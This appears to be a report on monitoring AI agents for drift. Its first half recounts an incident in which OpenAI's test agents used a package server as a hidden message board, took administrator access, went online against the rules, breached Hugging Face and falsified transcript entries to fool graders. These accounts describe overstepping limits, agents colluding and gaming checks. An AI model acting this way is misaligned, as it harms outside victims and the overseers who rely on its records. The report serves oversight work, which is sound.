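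OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this behaviour well before July. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about network scanning. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Network scanning is fairly normal in a hacking test, which may be why this alert seemed less serious than it was.

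The package server failed late on 4 July under the volume of agent activity. An alert on 5 July led responders to an unauthorised account and altered settings, which showed that the agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server. The tests resumed on 7 July, and early on 8 July agents were on the internet again. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the importance of the message board.

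Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The June alert is the clearest example, because the responders had identified both the test and the message board. More telemetry would not have changed the advice to let the run continue, but a rule forbidding agents from ever communicating across separate runs might have, because what the responders had found would have violated it.

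An even simpler rule, an alarm for unexpected files, could have worked sooner. The agents were supposed to use the server to install packages, and OpenAI dates the first arbitrary file an agent wrote there to 20 April. The alarm could have gone off that day, three months before OpenAI understood what its agents were doing. Permission checks would not have helped with the first message board in May, because OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential that let them write to the server.

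By July there was a great deal of evidence. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined a copy of the part of the server used as the main message board. It held about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files that the agents had exchanged. From an initial inspection, METR had the impression that under 5 per cent of the remaining entries looked like ordinary use of the server. Anyone who had opened the directory or plotted its size by day would have had a good chance of noticing the unusual activity.

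### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face had security telemetry from its own systems and, eventually, a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack, but it could not see the agents' prompts, instructions or reasoning. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a language model sorts the telemetry to separate real signals from daily noise, and that several related signals together revealed the breach.

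The company then used language models to reconstruct the attack from the log, which took hours instead of the days it would usually have expected. Its first attempt failed because commercial models refused to process a log full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. METR had the same problem analysing OpenAI's records until OpenAI gave it access to a model without the usual cyber-security filters. An institution that plans to use a language model to read its logs in an emergency should test it on realistic material beforehand.

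The log was good evidence of what the attacker had reached. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later account in which Hugging Face identified five datasets as the only customer content involved. Their names and files suggested a connection with the tests. But when Hugging Face first disclosed the breach, on 16 July, it did not know which model had carried out the attack or who was running it.

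OpenAI held most of the missing information without realising it. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual identity-related activity on the package server. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service, and on 20 July it contacted Hugging Face again about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because the attacker had used them. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the account where the agents had stored the files.

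Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. The match depended on credentials, a server name and an account name, and would have been much harder to make if either company had masked these in its logs to protect privacy. Keyed hashes would not have solved the problem, since two companies with different secret keys would get different hashes of the same credential.

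OpenAI's response also shows why an operator needs an accurate list of the models it is running. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the research model family involved was shut down. On 29 July, they shut down one more version, which had been receiving little traffic.

### How long each discovery took

Readers can calculate several delays from OpenAI's timeline and Hugging Face's disclosure. Hugging Face wrote on a Thursday that it had detected the breach "earlier this week", so its own delay can only be given as a range.

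| From | To | Delay | Record or event that led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent leaves the first message for other agents (12 May) | OpenAI connects its agents with the breach (20 July) | 69 days | Credentials in the agents' stored files |
| Agents gain administrator access to the package server (26 June) | Responders discover it (5 July) | 9 days | Server failure, then accounts and settings |
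| Agents regain internet access after the rebuild (8 July) | Alert that starts the main investigation (19 July) | 11½ days | Identity-related activity |
| Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face's live systems (11 July) | Hugging Face detects the breach (13 to 16 July) | About 2 to 5 days | Security telemetry |
| Hugging Face discloses the breach (16 July) | OpenAI connects its agents with it (20 July) | 4 days | Credentials, server name and outside account |
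| An unusual session on Salesforce's platform | Alert | 12 to 24 hours, as designed | Metadata on data access |

OpenAI had far richer records than Hugging Face but took longer to discover the breach. It had the agents' reasoning and tool calls, but it had not focused its monitoring on those workloads. Hugging Face had only outside evidence of what the agents were doing, but it had software to detect this kind of intrusion.

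All three of OpenAI's dated alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, fell on a weekend, and the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems on a Saturday. Neither company blames weekend staffing for its delay, but one of Hugging Face's first improvements was to page someone within minutes of a serious signal on any day of the week. Working hours still affect how soon a person deals with an agent's misbehaviour, though they may be a poor way to recognise it.

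According to Willison, the agents went from their first foothold in Hugging Face's systems to administrator control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A monitor with Salesforce's delay of 12 to 24 hours would probably have reported too late to prevent that. The same delay would hardly matter for detecting a refusal rate that rises over several months.

These delays may not be typical. Companies rarely publish this much detail, and here the victim had disclosed the breach before OpenAI knew it was involved. In late May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI research workload had used other people's exposed credentials to create material on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI described that episode in August as background to the July breach, and it might otherwise never have become public. Failures with no outside victim are even less likely to be reported.

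### Gaps and false entries in the transcripts

METR's report is the best available test of how reliable agents' own records are when examined afterwards. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions. They focused on 7 to 13 July and excluded both the models' training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

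The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved the exact time. They needed these estimates to tell which agent had an idea first and which ones copied it.

Choosing which transcripts to read was also difficult. OpenAI first supplied about 285, selected by searching for known signs of the intrusion, and later an overlapping set of 1,196 that mentioned the main message board. To see what was missing, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts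 had small gaps, though, so the collection captured only a little over 90 per cent of what happened there.

The agents wrongly believed that the software scoring their work would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify those records. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, at least one tool call appeared as a different command from the one that had run. METR found only small experiments that were easy to spot, and no case in which an agent deleted its history. It adds that fully successful tampering might leave no trace in a transcript.

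OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, saying that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those logs are separate from the transcripts METR read. Independent access records are the usual check, but OpenAI's package server was a poor source of them by the end. Agents had administrator access to the machines that ran it by 19 July, and METR's copy dates from 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had changed the messages, but could not rule it out.

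The records were also far too long for three people to read, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach, and used about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One overlooked a large part of the data when drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description.

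The investigators agree on what the agents did but differ on why they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the test. METR, which read their reasoning and messages, thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical post-mortem, said the agent seemed to be mapping out what it could do, according to Fortune (2026). The three explanations are partly compatible, and an agent's written reasoning is weak evidence of what caused its actions.

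METR took no payment for the work, but OpenAI set its scope and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. It also admits that in some drafting and redaction decisions it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to establish whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether it emerged suddenly. Such investigations could take weeks or months.

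### Slow change before the breach

The breach was an abrupt departure from the agents' task. They were instructed to exploit one weakness in one program, but within days about 700 of them were attacking an outside company. An alarm for contact with any unapproved system would have suited this kind of failure and required no baseline.

OpenAI found slower changes when it reviewed the training of the research model behind most of the attack. It used language models to read the written reasoning from past runs, and found that the model had increasingly probed systems outside its task during one training run. Training rewarded and so reinforced some of this behaviour, because it let the model complete tasks that were otherwise impossible.

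The figures for communication between agents are more useful for designing a monitor. The overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly level during training, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data with agents that should not have had it, rose sharply. A monitor that counted only unauthorised messages would have shown no change. The accounts-payable office could make the same mistake if it counted payments to unlisted accounts but ignored the amounts, because the count could stay at five a week while the average payment rose from £50 to £5,000.

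This drift occurred between successive versions of a model in training, so it doesn't show how a finished agent changes during months of office work. OpenAI also searched for these patterns after learning what they had led to. Still, the change was visible in records OpenAI already had, and it began before anyone outside the company was harmed.

It also helps explain why rebuilding the package server on 6 July didn't solve the problem. By Willison's timeline, training of the persistent research model began on 11 June, when it could already read messages that earlier agents had left on the server. OpenAI deleted the messages in July, but it thinks the model's training had probably made the idea of using the server this way more obvious. A new message board appeared within three days of the rebuild. Clearing an agent's memory or shared files may likewise fail to restore its old behaviour if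 the model has since been trained on their contents.

Unsolved tasks were another early sign. The test had 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 of them (22 per cent), yet those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not finish their work honestly looked for another way. An ordinary operator can watch for this by listing the jobs that its agent repeatedly fails to complete. In the accounts-payable office, these might be invoices from a subsidiary that never uses order numbers, and a clerk could take them over before the agent finds its own way of getting them paid.

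## The shortage of tools: expert workshops, surveys and products

Salesforce and OpenAI have the engineers to build monitoring for their own agents. An accounts-payable office would have to buy a product or assemble one from free software, and in 2025 even specialists were unsure what was available. At a workshop that spring, one participant asked whether commercial monitoring tools existed and whether anyone had assessed them.

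### The NIST workshops

Rao and colleagues recorded the question in their report for NIST, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025. Staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts attended. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' comments and passages from 87 papers by theme.

Participants found it hard to keep logs across distributed infrastructure, where the parts of a system run on separate machines. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, this is difficult for groups of agents because messages between machines take time, so nobody can record the state of every agent at the same instant. Even small timing errors can make events appear out of order. If the ledger's clock runs three seconds ahead of the payment service's, the records may show the accounts-payable agent paying an invoice before it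 searched for the matching order.

One participant said that each use case has its own logic for calculating metrics, which makes it hard for a standard product to supply baselines and review thresholds. This had kept the participant's organisation from building monitoring into a shared platform. For example, the share of invoices an agent refers to a clerk is a useful measure in accounts payable, but it has no equivalent for an agent that translates manuals.

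Participants mostly had questions about drift itself. They asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and what happens to drift monitoring when staff act quickly on its results. Quick action can hide drift. If a clerk edits the agent's instructions every time it starts to refer too few invoices, the referral rate will look steady in the logs, even though only the edits are keeping it steady. An operator would have to count the edits as well to detect the drift.

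The finding that institutions underuse their telemetry is based only on one participant's remark that people should think harder about what telemetry shows about usage patterns. Rao and colleagues list the finding under research on users.

The report collects opinions, so it can't show how common any of these problems is. Relatively few comments concerned infrastructure, the category that includes logging, perhaps because logging troubles fewer people or just because fewer infrastructure engineers attended. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 participants described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distribution platforms, though they could choose more than one role. The workshops also took place more than a year before some of the agent-monitoring products now on sale came out.

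### Surveys of institutions

The survey most relevant to behavioural drift came out in November 2026. Abnormal AI, a company that sells behaviour monitoring, questioned 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, according to IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior*. When asked where their largest investment in behavioural monitoring would go over the next two years, 43 per cent chose AI agents. The next most common answer was API integrations, at 14 per cent, according to Abnormal AI.

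In the same survey, 46 per cent said their organisations were "not at all effective" at establishing what normal behaviour looks like for agents. IT Brew gives 43.6 per cent for those who had difficulty with this. About two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective, according to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*. That leaves about 14 per cent for everything in between, an odd pattern for a question about skill.

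One explanation is that many respondents had no baselines to rate, since only about half said their organisation maintained them for AI agents, compared with 76 per cent for employees' sign-ins. If so, the 46 per cent may mostly be organisations that have not started, which would make it weak evidence of how hard the work is for those that have.

Some other answers from the same respondents are hard to reconcile. Eighty-seven per cent described behavioural baselining as mostly or comprehensively in operation, and about 72 per cent said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities (the accounts that software uses) than from people. A team that doesn't know what is normal for its agents would struggle to notice when they behave unusually, so these respondents may have been thinking of predictable software such as nightly backups.

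Self-ratings also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), 94 per cent of IT and security leaders were confident that their agents did not have more access than they needed. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 74 per cent said that agents often receive more access than necessary. The surveys had different respondents, but it is unlikely that both groups were right about agents in general. Cequence also asked a more useful question about practice, and found that only 33 per cent gave their agents the minimum access their work required.

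Another of the Alliance's surveys shows the same weakness. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports that 68 per cent of respondents were confident that they could monitor their agents, but 82 per cent had discovered agents they didn't know about. If both figures cover all 418 respondents, at least half were confident despite having found unknown agents. However, finding an unknown agent may be a sign that the monitoring has begun to work.

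The surveys that asked about incidents counted different things. Cequence asked about actions outside an agent's intended scope, and 65 per cent of organisations had seen one, though for more than half of these it was a near miss. In the Alliance's survey, nearly two-thirds reported an incident, and all of them said it had caused material harm. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) describes a survey by the security company Trellix in which 95 per cent of companies linked an agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident. These figures don't measure how common drift is, because all three could include an agent that read a single forbidden file but might leave out one that gradually became laxer within its permissions.

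Three separate findings of 21 per cent are also easy to confuse. Deloitte's figure is the share of companies with mature governance of agents, and "mature" is a matter of judgement. In the Alliance's survey of 418 people, 21 per cent had a formal process for retiring agents. Akto, which sells agent-security software, found that 21 per cent kept a complete, up-to-date inventory of their agents, tools and connections. Some figures attributed to the Alliance originally came from Akto's survey.

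Vineet writes in *The State of Agentic AI Security 2025* that only 21 per cent of enterprises have the visibility they need to secure their agents, and that the other 79 per cent have blind spots. Akto's question doesn't fully support this, because an organisation that logged every tool call but left one test agent off its list would be among the 79 per cent. The sample was also just over 100 people, so even if Akto had chosen them at random, the true figure could easily be eight points higher or lower.

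Security companies paid for most of these surveys, and the gap each one reports is often closely related to what its sponsor sells. Akto sells software that finds unlisted agents. Rubrik sells backup and recovery, and 88 per cent of its respondents could not undo an agent's actions without disrupting their systems, according to IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen*. The answers may still be accurate, since a company that sells a solution has good reason to study the problem. But the sponsor usually decides which problem to ask about, so the surveys are better evidence that a gap exists than that it is the most important one.

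| Survey | Respondents | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal AI | 525 security professionals at organisations with over 1,000 employees | Abnormal AI, which sells behaviour monitoring for people and agents |
| Akto, as Digital Commerce 360 (2025) describes it | Over 100 security and AI leaders in five industries | Akto, which sells tools to find and control agents |
| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | Token Security, a security company |
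| Cloud Security Alliance, September and November 2025 | 445 IT and security professionals | Zenity, which sells agent security and helped to write the questions |
| Cequence Security | IT and security leaders at large companies | Cequence, which sells protection for software interfaces and agents |
| Trellix, in Help Net Security | 600 heads of security at companies with over 1,000 employees | Trellix, which sells security software |
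| Rubrik, in IDM | Over 1,600 IT and security leaders | Rubrik, which sells backup and recovery |

### Capturing the records

To detect drift and respond to it, an institution has to capture records, join them across suppliers, build baselines, explain the alarms and act on them. Products exist for each stage, though most descriptions of them come from the companies that sell them.

OpenTelemetry is the main free option for capturing telemetry, but its conventions for agents are still unfinished. Akto's *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* advertises a commercial product that connects to more than 40 platforms for building agents, places a proxy between an agent and its MCP connectors, and logs every prompt, response and policy violation. Akto also says the product detects connectors that change how a tool behaves after the operator has approved it. That would catch one cause of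 drift that the agent's own version record might miss.

These products can record only the agents they are connected to. In Akto's survey, 38 per cent of organisations monitored their AI traffic from end to end, and 17 per cent continuously monitored the traffic between agents. Participants in the NIST workshops pointed out that employees may use AI services through personal accounts, and that institutions can't see what outside applications do with their data. If the vendor of the accounts-payable office's accounting software builds an agent into it, the office will get only the records the vendor decides to provide.

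Organisations are not always allowed to record more, either. In Trellix's survey, 46 per cent of respondents named privacy, legal and compliance limits as a barrier to detecting insider incidents, more than named any other barrier.

Amy Chang, who leads AI threat research at Cisco, says in Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (2026) that organisations just starting to add language models to their systems don't need agent telemetry yet. This is sensible advice while a model only drafts letters for a clerk to check, but it stops applying once the model can pay invoices.

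### Joining records across suppliers

Several products map what each agent can access. Abnormal's AI Agent Security links agents to their identities, systems and permissions, according to Help Net Security's *Abnormal AI brings governance, cloud security, and threat investigation into one suite* (2026). Akto similarly maps the tools each agent can use and the data each tool touches.

A map like this would show that the accounts-payable agent can use the payment service, but not which run produced a particular payment or which clerk started that run. Many institutions would struggle to find out. More than two-thirds of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey could not clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. In a survey by the security company Proofpoint, 41 per cent could not correlate threats across channels such as email, cloud applications and AI assistants.

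One participant in the NIST workshops wanted a common layer that would work across all providers. An institution can add its own run identifiers to the systems it controls, but an outside payment service has to agree to accept and store them, and using a monitoring product doesn't secure that agreement.

### Building baselines

Abnormal says its AI Governance product sets a behavioural baseline for every AI tool and agent and flags departures from it. Help Net Security's *Abnormal AI extends behavioral security to identities, AI systems, and insider threats* (2026) gives the example of an agent that suddenly gains access far beyond its role. This example does little to show why baselines are needed, because a log of permission changes would show the same thing without any history.

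Exabeam, which sells software that learns users' habits, claims in BetaNews' *Exabeam delivers greater insight into behavior of AI agents* to have been the first to apply this method to AI agents. Its free tool, Praxen, compares an agent's written role with its permissions, tools, memory and configuration. Exabeam presents Praxen as a check before deployment, but an operator could also run it after each change to see whether the agent's setup still fits its role. Because Praxen examines how the agent is set up, it would not detect a correctly configured agent that had begun to guess at unclear totals.

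All such products have trouble with agents that work irregularly. A healthcare security leader quoted by Help Net Security described people who use a system several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. An agent that prepares annual accounts would look just as suspicious when it returned. An agent that exists for 30 seconds creates a different problem, because it may be gone before anybody can identify it.

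An operator choosing a product would want to know how many real cases of drift it catches and how often it flags a healthy agent. The vendors' announcements describe what the products do, but they can't replace an independent test. Akto's page lists customer ratings, industry awards and security certifications, none of which measures detection. Abbasi and colleagues' test of Meta's AlignmentCheck came closer to what an operator needs, but it covered hijacked agents rather than lasting changes in behaviour.

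Without independent results on drift detection, an operator should treat a vendor's claim as unproven and run its own trial. The accounts-payable office could copy its agent, remove the order-matching rule from the copy's instructions, and run 200 old invoices through both versions. The product should raise an alarm about the altered copy, and any alarms about the original would give a first estimate of the false-alarm rate.

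### Explaining alarms

Exabeam says another of its products, Nova, analyses agents' "intent and execution patterns" to give analysts explainable findings (Channel Post MEA, *Exabeam Extends Insider Threat Detection To AI Agents With Google Cloud*). Logs do not record an agent's intent, so Nova has to infer it, and the inference could be wrong in the same ways as any other model's account of why an agent acted.

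Analysts usually need plainer information. To judge whether an agent had a reason to open a file, they need to know what somebody asked it to do and whose permissions it was using. To assess drift, they also need the log of changes to the agent. A product can show this log beside the alarm only if it receives a record of every change, which again depends on capturing and joining the records.

Only about a third of organisations in Proofpoint's survey said they were fully prepared to investigate an incident involving AI or an agent.

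### Acting on alarms

According to tbreak, Abnormal's cloud product can isolate a workload or revoke a credential when it detects suspicious activity, either automatically or after human review, as the customer chooses. Akto says it can block a tool call before it runs. These are good responses to an intrusion but too drastic for most drift. If the accounts-payable office revoked its agent's credential because referrals had fallen from 5 to 3 per cent, payments to all its suppliers would stop.

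The right response to drift depends on the cause. The office might restore an earlier version of the instructions, delete a note from memory, go back to an older model or decide that the new behaviour is fine. Staff can do all of these by hand, but somebody has to decide beforehand who makes the choice. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was often unclear what the plan was after a monitor found an anomaly.

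Surveys of response times mostly cover sudden events. In Cequence's survey, 32 per cent of organisations could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 55 per cent needed hours and manual steps. Trellix's respondents reported taking about seven hours to detect an insider incident of any kind and another eight to respond. Fifteen hours in total is slow when an agent is copying a customer database, but would be very fast for drift that had built up over three months.

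Undoing what the agent has done can be harder than stopping it. The office can restore last month's instructions in a minute, but it can't as easily recover 40 payments sent to the wrong accounts.

### The dispute over data and methods

Splunk, which sells software for searching and analysing logs, argues that institutions already have the detection methods they need. In *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep*, Sharad says security teams can monitor agents with the routine they already use for dishonest employees: find the data, learn what is normal, decide what to measure, choose a technique and test it. He says they lack a view of the agent, and calls this "a telemetry problem before it is a modeling one". His article promotes Splunk's training sessions, and Splunk stands to gain if customers decide they need more telemetry.

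A good deal still supports his view. Chi-squared and cumulative-sum tests are much older than AI agents, and a rule that forbids payments without a ledger search needs only the right records. Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, made a similar point to IT Brew, even though her company sells baselines. She said organisations struggle to define normal behaviour because they lack a good grasp of which agents they have or how to govern them.

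Calibration is also a problem, and more telemetry does not solve it. In Abnormal's survey, respondents most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to wider baselining. Dubey's transferred monitor had the records it needed but still failed on the new model until he recalibrated it. Even a complete log would not settle which baseline to use for an agent. Sharad concedes that judging an agent by human standards may cause many false positives, while treating it as ordinary automation may let it escape notice.

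The two positions are closer than they seem, because calibration also requires data, though of a kind that telemetry doesn't contain. A trace can show that the accounts-payable agent paid an invoice without referring it to a clerk, but not whether a careful clerk would have wanted to see it. Somebody has to review a sample of runs and mark which ones were sound before the office can measure its false-alarm rate. Participants in the NIST workshops complained about the lack of such reliable examples to check against.

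Splunk is right to put better telemetry first, because nobody can calibrate a monitor without records. An institution that only improves its telemetry will be able to enforce rules and investigate incidents, but it won't know how far to trust its drift alarms.

### Storage, staff and who pays

For a single agent, storage is probably the smallest cost. If each model call by the accounts-payable agent involves 20,000 tokens of text, or about 80 kilobytes, and each invoice takes five calls, a hundred invoices a day would produce 40 megabytes of prompts and outputs. That is about 5 gigabytes in six months, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. A thousand such agents would produce 40 gigabytes a day, and storage costs would start to matter if the company's log platform charged by volume.

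Reading the records costs more than keeping them. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, having a language model read all of the accounts-payable agent's records would cost $10 a day, or $10,000 a day for 1,000 such agents. Participants in the NIST workshops said that long agent tasks put a particular strain on resources, and that organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost. Counting tool calls is far cheaper, so most operators should count all of them and have a model read only a sample of the records.

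Staff time can cost even more. Just over half of the respondents to Abnormal's survey said their organisations typically needed at least four hours to investigate and resolve a behavioural anomaly, whether or not it involved AI. Two such alarms a day would keep one person fully occupied. The NIST participants also struggled to hire qualified experts and train existing staff. One warned that an organisation without enough expertise could have blind spots and be overconfident.

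More than 80 per cent of Rubrik's respondents said agents require more work in manual oversight than they save. This answer may reflect frustration more than careful accounting. If it were accurate, most of these organisations would be better off without agents, yet 46 per cent of the organisations in Cequence's survey were already extending them across several departments.

In Akto's survey, 30 per cent of organisations relied on their own scripts or custom tools. Vineet takes this as a clear sign that the market lacks mature products, but for some of these organisations it may have been a good choice. An office that knows what a correct payment looks like can write simple checks like Dubey's in-house without paying for a product.

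It is less clear who should pay for the rest. One NIST participant said developers need customers to want monitoring features, because otherwise customers have no incentive to pay extra for them. But customers can't pay to see the parts of the system that the supplier keeps private. Rao and colleagues cite a prediction that model developers may have to accept slightly weaker models or higher running costs to keep their agents easy to monitor, a trade-off called the "monitorability tax". Developers would presumably pass some of any extra cost on to customers.

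Inside an institution, it is often unclear who owns the budget. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 28 per cent of respondents said the security team was responsible for agents' identities and access, 21 per cent said development or engineering, and 19 per cent said IT. Titus recommends giving every agent an owner, who would help define what is normal for it. For the accounts-payable agent, the finance manager is the natural choice, because they know what a proper payment looks like, but they have probably never had to budget for telemetry.
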